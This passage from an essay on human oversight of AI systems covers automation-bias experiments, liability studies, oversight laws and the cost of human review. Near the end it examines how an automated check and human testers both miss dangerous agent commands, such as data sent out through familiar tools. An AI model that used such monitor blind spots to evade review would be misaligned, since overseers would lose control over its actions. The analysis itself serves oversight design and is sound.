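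A court's penalty can fall on people who never saw the brief. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, the judge made two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for $5,000. The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes a New York case in which a client lost by default because his lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings.

It's unclear whether these punishments have made lawyers more careful. By Vaquill AI's count, American cases involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, with another 361 in 2026 by 12 October. But lawyers also used AI more over those years, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs they filed, so the share with invented citations may have fallen. There might also have been many more cases without the sanctions. Still, the figures show that a signature and a well-publicised risk of punishment aren't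 enough to make everyone check.

One reason may be that the risk looks small. If one unchecked brief in a hundred led to a $3,000 fine, the average cost would be $30 a brief, far less than most lawyers charge for an hour. That figure leaves out damage to the lawyer's reputation, which can be much worse. A federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience resigned in March 2026 over such a brief.

Naming more people doesn't guarantee that anyone checks, either. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a Californian dispute over a Labrador in which one side's lawyer cited two invented cases. The other side's firm didn't notice, cited them in its own filings and included them in a draft order, which a judge signed. Everyone who signed was answerable for checking, and each may have assumed that someone else had done it.

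### Does expecting to answer make people more careful?

Experiments can test this more directly by telling some people that they will have to justify themselves and comparing their errors with those of people who weren't told this.

Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, shows how large the problem is without any such pressure. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The computer stayed silent about six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, while those without it missed 0.18. The computer also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges on the same screen were always right. They made these errors even though they thought the computer was less reliable than it was (about 81 per cent, rather than 94).

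In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) required some students to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. This is the standard evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. It also suggests that what people have to answer for matters. Cigna, for example, used a monthly scorecard to hold its doctors answerable for the number of claims they cleared.

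Other studies had mixed results. In an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who were held accountable. In a later experiment with a decision-support dashboard, people checked more when told that the system could make errors, but not when told about their responsibility.

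Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability in work with automation. In both, the researcher was present as an authority figure, whereas a doctor working through her inbox has no such figure present. Wilkins therefore told 20 people that they would be interviewed after a computer game and 20 others that nobody was collecting data. The groups played differently, but they gave similar answers when asked how prepared they were to justify their decisions. The second group may also have stopped trying because they thought nobody was recording the game.

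According to a review that Wilkins cites, accountability usually helps most when people don't know their audience and learn of the accountability before they decide. A named owner normally knows her audience well. If the doctor's manager wants an empty inbox, the doctor can satisfy him by working faster.

There is fair evidence that expecting to answer for their decisions can make people more careful for an hour in a laboratory. No one has tested whether it still makes the doctor more careful on her two-hundredth order of the week, when nobody has asked her about the first 199.

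A careful person also has to make the right checks to catch errors. Skitka's students only had to look at another part of the screen. Most of the programmers in Dissanayake's study checked something too, but many of their checks were too general to reveal the defect. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in AI-assisted filings. Invented cases made up 53 per cent of the errors, and nearly all the rest misdescribed or misquoted real cases, so a lawyer who confirmed only that each case existed would have missed almost half. Accountability can also lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment in which managers predicted how much consumers would like advertisements, warns that accountability may not improve decisions.

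### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overrules an AI

An owner who fears blame may protect herself in ways that don't protect the patient. Whether that fear is justified depends partly on how jurors judge her, which Bernstein and colleagues tested in two experiments.

The earlier study appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) describes how 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

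In the brain-bleed case, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved and 50.0 per cent did when an AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient. The pattern was the same in the lung-cancer case, where 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI, and about 64 to 65 per cent did in the other two conditions.

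Information about the AI's errors changed these judgements. Among jurors who learned that the AI had also missed the bleed and that only 1 per cent of its all-clear results were wrong, just 34.0 per cent sided with the patient, perhaps because the bleed now seemed hard for anyone to find. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people also have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts an AI once they know that it isn't perfect.

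The later experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied only when the radiologist read the scan. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports the responses of 282 people who read about the same kind of missed bleed. In both versions an AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference is probably between about 11 and 33 percentage points.

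The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and disregarded the same correct warning. Jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent view first. A hospital could use this to protect its doctors, but the experiment doesn't show that reading twice finds more bleeds. Reading twice also takes longer, and in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to weigh that trade-off for itself.

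### Does blame push owners to defer?

These results give a radiologist a reason to go along with an AI's alarms. If she overrules one and is wrong, jurors will judge her more harshly than if she had worked without AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". If the radiologist accepts a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary test but rarely sues. Patients then bear the anxiety of extra scans, and everyone shares the cost.

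A radiologist who accepted every AI alarm for fear of blame would avoid that harsher judgement, but she would be less useful as a reviewer because she would never correct a false alarm.

The same incentive appears when an AI recommends a treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people in the United States and Germany to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The doctor had given either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and had either followed or rejected the AI's advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. These are the averages for 1,202 American laypeople:

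| | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the unusual dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The doctor lost more points for going against the AI (0.42, whichever dose she chose) than for giving the unusual dose (0.29). Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer introduced this design with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), and Tacconelli and colleagues replicated their result. The results were less consistent in the German samples, where physicians clearly marked the doctor down for going against the AI only when she gave the unusual dose, and laypeople only when she gave the standard one.

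Tacconelli and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests the risk of being sued needn't stop doctors from using AI. But the same pattern is a problem for a clinic that counts on its doctors to object. The penalty is modest, since every American average is above the midpoint of the scale.

These experiments did not observe doctors making decisions, so they show that an incentive exists but not that doctors act on it. Participants read a short text alone, with no witnesses, cross-examination or discussion with other jurors. They always knew that the patient had come to harm. When the radiologist had overruled the AI, they also knew that the AI had been right, which makes the mistake look more obvious than it would have at the time. Most real malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. The differences between versions of a story are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages,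 and the 74.7 per cent figure is not a doctor's chance of losing in court.

### The moral crumple zone

Another objection is that a named owner can take the blame for a failure she could hardly have prevented. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

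The Tempe safety driver partly fits this description. Uber had designed a system that gave her almost no warning, and prosecutors charged her, but she was also watching a show. The clinic's doctor would fit it better if she had ten seconds per order, no medication list and a manager who released the orders she refused.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) tested whether people blame the human when she has little control. In the study, 300 adults in China read about a legal decision that had gone wrong and rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI each were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

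| What the reviewer did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Decided alone, using the AI to find and organise documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Could inspect, revise or reject the AI's recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Participants held the human less responsible as her role shrank, which counts against the strongest version of Elish's claim. But they still rated a reviewer who did little more than confirm close to the middle of the responsibility scale. The responsibility she lost went to an AI that can't explain itself in court or pay anyone. Liu and Li didn't ask about the developer or the institution, so we can't tell whether participants would have blamed either of those instead. Their measure also averages questions about legal responsibility, accountability and blame, so participants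 may have excused the reviewer from blame while still expecting her to explain. Several features of the scenarios changed together, and all the participants were under 36.

### How a jury divided the fault in Florida

In August 2025, a jury had to decide how much responsibility Tesla bore for a fatal crash as the designer of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. He looked away after dropping his phone, and the car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

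The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla has to pay its third of the compensation, about $42.6 million, and all of the punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant and pays nothing under the verdict, although he had settled with the victims earlier, according to CBT News. Tesla therefore has to pay about three-quarters of the total award, although it was found only a third responsible.

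The Tesla verdict is evidence that a supervisor's obvious failure needn't clear the company that designed the arrangement. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) comments that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not persuade juries. The case isn't a good example of a crumple zone, because McGee could have braked at any moment.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. In September, the victims' side argued that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla told the appeals court that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

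The best answer to Elish is to separate the duty to explain from blame, and to match blame to control. A doctor who has to explain what happened can say that she had ten seconds per order, and this may be how the clinic or a court learns that the workflow was at fault. She will say so only if an explanation isn't automatically treated as a confession. Courts have treated candid lawyers more mildly, which shows that institutions can reward an honest account while still penalising the error.

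### When oversight becomes an excuse

Ben Green raises a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight makes faulty or controversial systems look acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to reject. Both the agency and the seller can then blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

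If he is right, naming an owner could increase harm even when it makes her more careful. Suppose the clinic's AI proposes 20 dangerous prescriptions a month and an unnamed reviewer catches 60 per cent of them, so eight get through. The clinic then names a doctor as owner, and she catches 70 per cent. Reassured, the managers let the AI handle twice as many patients, so it proposes 40 dangerous prescriptions a month and 12 get through.

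A defender of named owners can reply that the harm in this example comes from the managers' decision to expand, and that removing the doctor's name wouldn't make the AI any safer and would leave the patient's family with nobody to ask. This reply is sound, but it justifies naming an owner only as a way to get explanations. A defender who makes it gives up the claim that the doctor's name makes the system safe enough to use.

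Green proposes placing the burden on the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review before using it. A clinic could do something similar by planting errors in test orders and measuring how many its doctors catch before it lets the AI prescribe. If they miss too many, the clinic should redesign the workflow or not let the AI prescribe, and the manager who makes that decision should sign it.

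## What the law accepts as a human decision

A person's approval can also change which laws apply to a decision. Someone affected by a machine's decision may have a right to an explanation or a human review, but may not have that right if a human made the decision. Organisations therefore have a reason to have a person approve a machine's decisions, even if that person never considers them.

The main rules differ in how they divide the work, who must act, and whether compliance depends on what that person did or only on someone being present.

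| Rule | Legal force | Division of work | Who must act | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Binding, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Any pattern in which a person can override and stop the system | People with competence, training and authority | Whether they are able to intervene |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | The same | A gate that needs two people | Two such people | Whether each verified the match separately |
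| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Binding since 2018 | A human decision, with exceptions | Nobody in particular | Whether the decision was "solely" automated |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Binding since February 2026 | A human decision, or safeguards if there is none | Nobody in particular | Whether human involvement was meaningful |
| California's SB 947 | Binding from July 2027 | A gate before dismissal or discipline that rests mainly on software | "A human" | Whether that person corroborated the output |
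| California's SB 1120 | Binding since January 2025 | A clinician makes the decision | A licensed clinician | Whether she considered the patient's own case |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Voluntary | Gates at important points | People the organisation has made responsible | Whether oversight works over time |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use for hiring or lenders use to assess credit. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse an output and stop the system safely, according to *Article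 14*, the European Commission's official copy of the text.

None of this requires a person to approve anything in advance. An AI that acts immediately while a person watches can comply if its override and stop controls suit the risk. Article 14 is therefore compatible with all four patterns, including monitor-and-respond.

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it only requires providers to enable people to stay aware of it. A provider might try to meet that duty with a paragraph in the manual. The programmers in Dissanayake's study had a warning of this kind and still missed most of the silent defects. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce, and that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can't control how many cases a lender gives each employee.

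Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't define how much time counts as support. It doesn't require the deployer to name one person who answers for each decision, so an overseer needn't be a named owner.

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from their faces on a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a second officer who merely agrees with the first adds little. However, one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, suggests that it can be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications.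 Nobody could tell from such a log whether either person had compared the faces.

The second check isn't required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, according to the copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception may remove the second person from some of the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

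No provider or deployer has to follow Articles 14 and 26 yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the Act's general application date. National Law Review reports that it postponed the start for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, credit and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under product safety law, which would include the clinic's AI if it counts as a medical device of the relevant kind. Both new dates apply to the sections of the Act that contain the two articles.

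### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (quoted in the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*). An organisation can automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

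If a human makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. The text doesn't say how much the human has to do.

The Dutch data protection authority applied the article in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell below a threshold, with no human involved in the decision. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* also cites the duty to inform people. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Uber said it had ended both practices by 2022 and that its current policies include human review.

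Given the regulator's findings, the only question in the case was whether a human was present. The case would have been much harder to judge if an employee had clicked "confirm" on every deactivation.

The EU Court of Justice came closer to that problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weightings secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time a score was too low.

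Under Baum and Laux's test, a bank employee who has to approve each refusal is in the loop, because no refusal goes out without her. After SCHUFA, her approval may not change the credit agency's legal position, because an earlier score can still be the decision even when a human acts last. The Court was also concerned that, if only the bank had made a decision, the customer would have had to ask the bank about a calculation it usually couldn't explain.

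Suppose a clerk at a lender confirms 200 proposals a day to grant or refuse loans. Over seven and a half working hours, he has two minutes and 15 seconds for each. If an outside agency supplies a credit score and he refuses nearly everyone whose score is low, the score is probably the decision, even though he confirms each refusal. If he regularly lends to people with low scores after reading their payslips, the lender draws less strongly on the score.

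The judgment concerns the score's influence on the decision and sets no percentage. This makes it difficult to classify a clerk who checks every file carefully but still agrees with an accurate score 99 per cent of the time. He has evaluated each file himself, but the lender's figures would look the same if he had copied the score.

SCHUFA also doesn't directly settle cases where the lender's own AI produces the proposal, because no outside agency is involved. Those cases depend on whether the clerk's confirmation makes the decision more than "solely" automated. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, addressed this in 2019, when the UK still applied the EU regulation. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO's view was that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and can't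 demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This wording has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the official text of the separate rules for law enforcement, contains the same test.

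Parliament didn't spell out what makes involvement meaningful, apart from requiring organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling. The ICO filled in the rest in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" means automated decision-making). It recommends that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
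- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, though the ICO leaves out the reviewer's intentions and her ability to concentrate. The ICO wants the reviewer to apply them to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either. The organisation should keep a record of how the human took part.

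The result for the lender's clerk depends on how he works:

| What the clerk does with 200 proposals | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Reads each file, understands the score's limits and can refuse | Meaningful involvement |
| Reads 20 files and confirms the other 180 unread | 180 solely automated decisions |
| Reads all 200, but a manager reverses every change he makes | No meaningful involvement, because he has no authority |
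| Reads the files after the lender has sent its letters | No meaningful involvement, because he is too late |

The last row shows that monitor-and-respond doesn't normally pass this test, because a reviewer who can only reverse a decision after it has taken effect wasn't involved in making it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls such later review "human intervention", a safeguard people can request after a solely automated decision, and distinguishes it from "human involvement" in the decision itself. A short veto period before the letters go out could qualify, but only for the cases the clerk reviews in time.

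If a decision counts as solely automated, the legal consequences are milder in the UK than in the EU. A British lender may generally make such decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, including health data. If the clinic's doctor approved prescriptions without reading them, and the prescriptions counted as significant decisions, the clinic would need the patient's explicit consent or another special legal ground.

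The ICO's criteria are draft guidance and may change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the ICO planned to issue the final guidance that summer. A statutory code of practice should follow, but probably won't take effect before 2027. The code will carry more weight than the guidance, because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

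### Dismissals and insurance denials in California

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on one for such a decision, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

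This is a gate, because the decision can't lawfully go ahead without the human check, but the check can be shallow. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text, which allows the reviewer to corroborate the output with the same data the system used to produce it. The California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis describes an earlier version that required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* summarises the law as requiring other evidence, such as performance reviews, but the final text makes such evidence optional.

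Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because she scanned few parcels last week. The reviewer opens the scanner log, sees few scans and confirms the recommendation. He has checked that the software read its data correctly, but he has missed that her scanner was broken for two days. He would have found out by talking to her supervisor, but he can apparently comply with the law without doing so.

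The law's rules on notice and proof are stronger. The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and must give her a human contact. The contact needn't be the reviewer, and the law doesn't require any particular training for either. Once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system, so it has a reason to keep evidence of the review. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although a court can order further remedies.

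Much will depend on the word "primarily". National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law doesn't define it, so an employer could say that its managers merely consult the score. The EU's judges faced a similar problem in SCHUFA and looked at how strongly the user drew on the score, but Californian courts don't have to follow them.

California's SB 1120, a health insurance law, is much more specific about who the human must be. Since January 2025, an AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may decide that care isn't medically necessary. That professional must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

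The insurance law tests engagement more directly than SB 947 does because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening any files, as Cigna's doctors did in 2022 according to ProPublica, could hardly claim to have considered each patient's history. An investigator could use the access logs to check whether the doctor had opened the files, without having to find out what the doctor was thinking. The logs would be less useful against a doctor who opened the files without reading them.

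California has also passed a rule for care itself, AB 1979, which according to PYMNTS bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. The clinic's AI could presumably still draft a prescription for the doctor to assess. It is less clear whether she would have exercised any judgment if she approved it by reflex.

### Singapore's framework and the ICO's advice on agents

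Most of these laws assume a single decision about a person, but an AI agent may take hundreds of small steps before anything important happens. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, addresses this. It recommends that organisations clearly divide responsibility for an agent between the people involved and define checkpoints where a human must approve the agent's next action. It suggests placing these checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions. For the clinic, that would mean a checkpoint before an order goes to the pharmacy, but not before the AI looks up a patient's record.

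The framework also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight remains effective, partly because of automation bias. This goes further than requiring a trained reviewer, since a trained reviewer can still stop paying attention. But the framework is voluntary, so a company that skips the audits breaks no law.

The ICO has begun similar work, asking on 8 October 2026 for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects approval thresholds in proportion to what an agent can do with personal data, and suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. That suggestion comes closer to a named owner than anything else in these documents, but owning an agent differs from owning a piece of its work. For example, a manager might own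 the clinic's AI while the doctor answers for each prescription.

### Do these rules reward a signature?

Critics can object that laws of this kind encourage approval in name only. A lender that openly lets its AI decide has to explain this to customers and offer them a human review. If it pays a clerk to click "confirm" 200 times a day, it can claim that a human decided and offer neither. The customer is then worse off than if the lender had been open about the AI, because the AI still makes the decision but she loses the explanation and the review. Green's criticism of oversight policies applies here, since the clerk's presence makes the system look acceptable.

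Some signs suggest that organisations treat human involvement loosely. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they implement it inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO as saying, after it looked at recruitment, that more safeguards need to apply than its evidence suggests are in place. Neither finding shows that employers hire people just to click "approve", and many may sincerely believe that a glance at a ranked list is a human decision.

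Defenders reply that the better rules require much more than a signature. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that governance specialists think oversight relies on people with enough "AI literacy, training and authority". Article 26(2) of the Act will make most of this a legal duty for deployers of high-risk systems. A regulator can then ask for the clerk's training records, his workload and examples of his refusals that took effect. It can also find the lender at fault before anyone proves that the clerk approved a bad loan decision.

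Such a duty can be expensive for a lender. If a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing 200 proposals a day takes 20 hours, which requires three clerks instead of one. The lender can hire two more clerks, send fewer cases to the AI, or admit that the AI is deciding and give customers the rights that come with an automated decision. Any of these is better for the customer than having one clerk pretend to review every proposal.

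The reply works for rules that specify what the reviewer needs or must consider, as Article 26(2), the ICO's draft and the insurance law do. It is weaker for SB 947, under which an employer can direct an untrained person to compare a score with its own data. It also depends on regulators asking for the records. Some of the duties won't start to apply for more than a year.

Even full compliance wouldn't show that reviewers catch errors, and none of these rules sets a minimum detection rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective human oversight. If the lender planted known errors among the clerk's 200 proposals, a regulator would learn more from the results than from his training certificate.

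## Choosing and combining the patterns

An organisation has to provide a human decision where the law requires one, however much time that takes. For the rest of its work, it can choose among the four patterns, so it needs a way to tell which steps are worth a person's time.

### When a human check pays

Checking an action pays if

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c* + *w*

Here *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, and *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. The added detection rate, *d*, is the share of harmful actions that only this check would stop. The value of the reviewer's time is *c*, and *w* is the loss from delaying the work, including the trouble caused by refusing sound actions.

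In an invented example, one action in 1,000 causes a loss of $50,000, so the expected loss is $50 per action. A reviewer's time costs $2 a minute. If five minutes of careful reading catches 90 per cent of harmful actions, it saves an average of $45 per action and costs $10, a net gain of $35. If a ten-second click catches 13.6 per cent, the rate for Anthropic's testers, it saves $6.80 and costs 33 cents, a net gain of $6.47.

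Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on the cost of delay and how often actions are harmful. If holding the action until a reviewer is free costs $40, the careful review costs $50 in all and is no longer worth it. If only one action in 100,000 is harmful, the careful review is worth 45 cents and the click less than 7 cents, so both cost more than they are worth.

Some engineers already reason this way without the arithmetic. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published about three of its customers, quotes Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto, who weighs the time he saves against what the agent could plausibly get wrong and how catastrophic that would be. When he works on live infrastructure, he goes back to checking each action by hand.

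The rule needs accurate inputs, and organisations seldom know how often their AI makes a dangerous mistake. The cost of review and the harm from a mistake may also fall on different people. The clinic pays for the doctor's time but the patient suffers the bleeding, so a clinic that counts only its own losses will review too little.

### Reversible actions and high volumes

Being able to undo a harmful action reduces the loss only if someone notices in time. If staff notice 80 per cent of harmful actions soon enough to reverse them for $500 each, the expected loss falls from $50 to $10.40 per action. A review that catches 90 per cent of harmful actions is then worth $9.36, slightly less than its $10 cost, so the organisation would do better to let the AI act and monitor the results. If staff notice only half of the harmful actions in time, the expected loss is $25.25 and the review is worth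 about $23, which is more than it costs.

The number of actions affects how well people review them. Reviewing 1,000 actions a day at five minutes each takes 83 hours, which requires more than ten full-time reviewers. A single reviewer would have 29 seconds for each action, and nobody should expect her to catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones.

The organisation can instead sort the actions by risk. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 account for 80 per cent of the expected harm. Carefully reviewing one of these is worth $720, and one person can review all 50 in just over four hours. Reviewing one of the other 950 is worth about $9.50, a little less than it costs. These figures depend on sorting the actions correctly, so someone should still review a random sample of the 950.

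These considerations suggest a pattern for each kind of work. Monitor-and-respond suits frequent actions that staff can reverse. Propose-and-confirm suits a few separate actions that are hard to undo, if the confirmation prompt can show what matters. Draft-and-review suits work where the right answer depends on wording or judgement. Gate-and-block suits cases where a rule can describe a severe harm in advance, such as a dangerous combination of drugs.

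### What a person adds to an automated check

The added detection rate depends on the other checks already in place. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5 per cent. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they should have caught 13.6 per cent of the 116, or about 16. A shortfall that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times.

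The most likely explanation is that the same commands are hard for both people and the check to recognise as dangerous. Almost anyone can see the danger in a command that erases a disk, but both may miss one that sends data out through a familiar tool. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the pattern.

Adding one of these testers to the check would raise the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. With the invented costs above, that increase is worth about 28 cents per action, less than the 33-cent cost of a ten-second click. Adding the check to a tester would raise the share from 13.6 to 89.6 per cent.

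Someone who sees only the rare cases that the check escalates might do much better than the testers. She would have fewer prompts to get used to and more time for each, and she would know from the escalation that something may be wrong. Refusing would also be a normal part of her job, as it was in Yan's experiment, where people stopped about 60 per cent of the unrequested actions. But Anthropic's experiment didn't test how people handle escalated cases, because its testers met the dangerous command in a stream of ordinary prompts.

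Escalation also has a limit that closer attention can't remove. If the check sends the person only the commands it blocks, she never sees the 116 it let through. She can approve sound actions it blocked by mistake, but she can also overturn correct blocks. If she answered as the testers did, she would approve 800 of the 937 commands the check had stopped.

To catch what the check misses, the human owner has to see some actions that it didn't flag. A company could send her a random sample, or every action of a certain kind, such as any change to a live database.

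### How auto mode works

Auto mode, which is replacing the single-action prompts in Claude Code, sends most commands to the check before they run. Actions that only read files usually skip the check. Most edits inside the project folder also skip it, because a developer can review and reverse them later.

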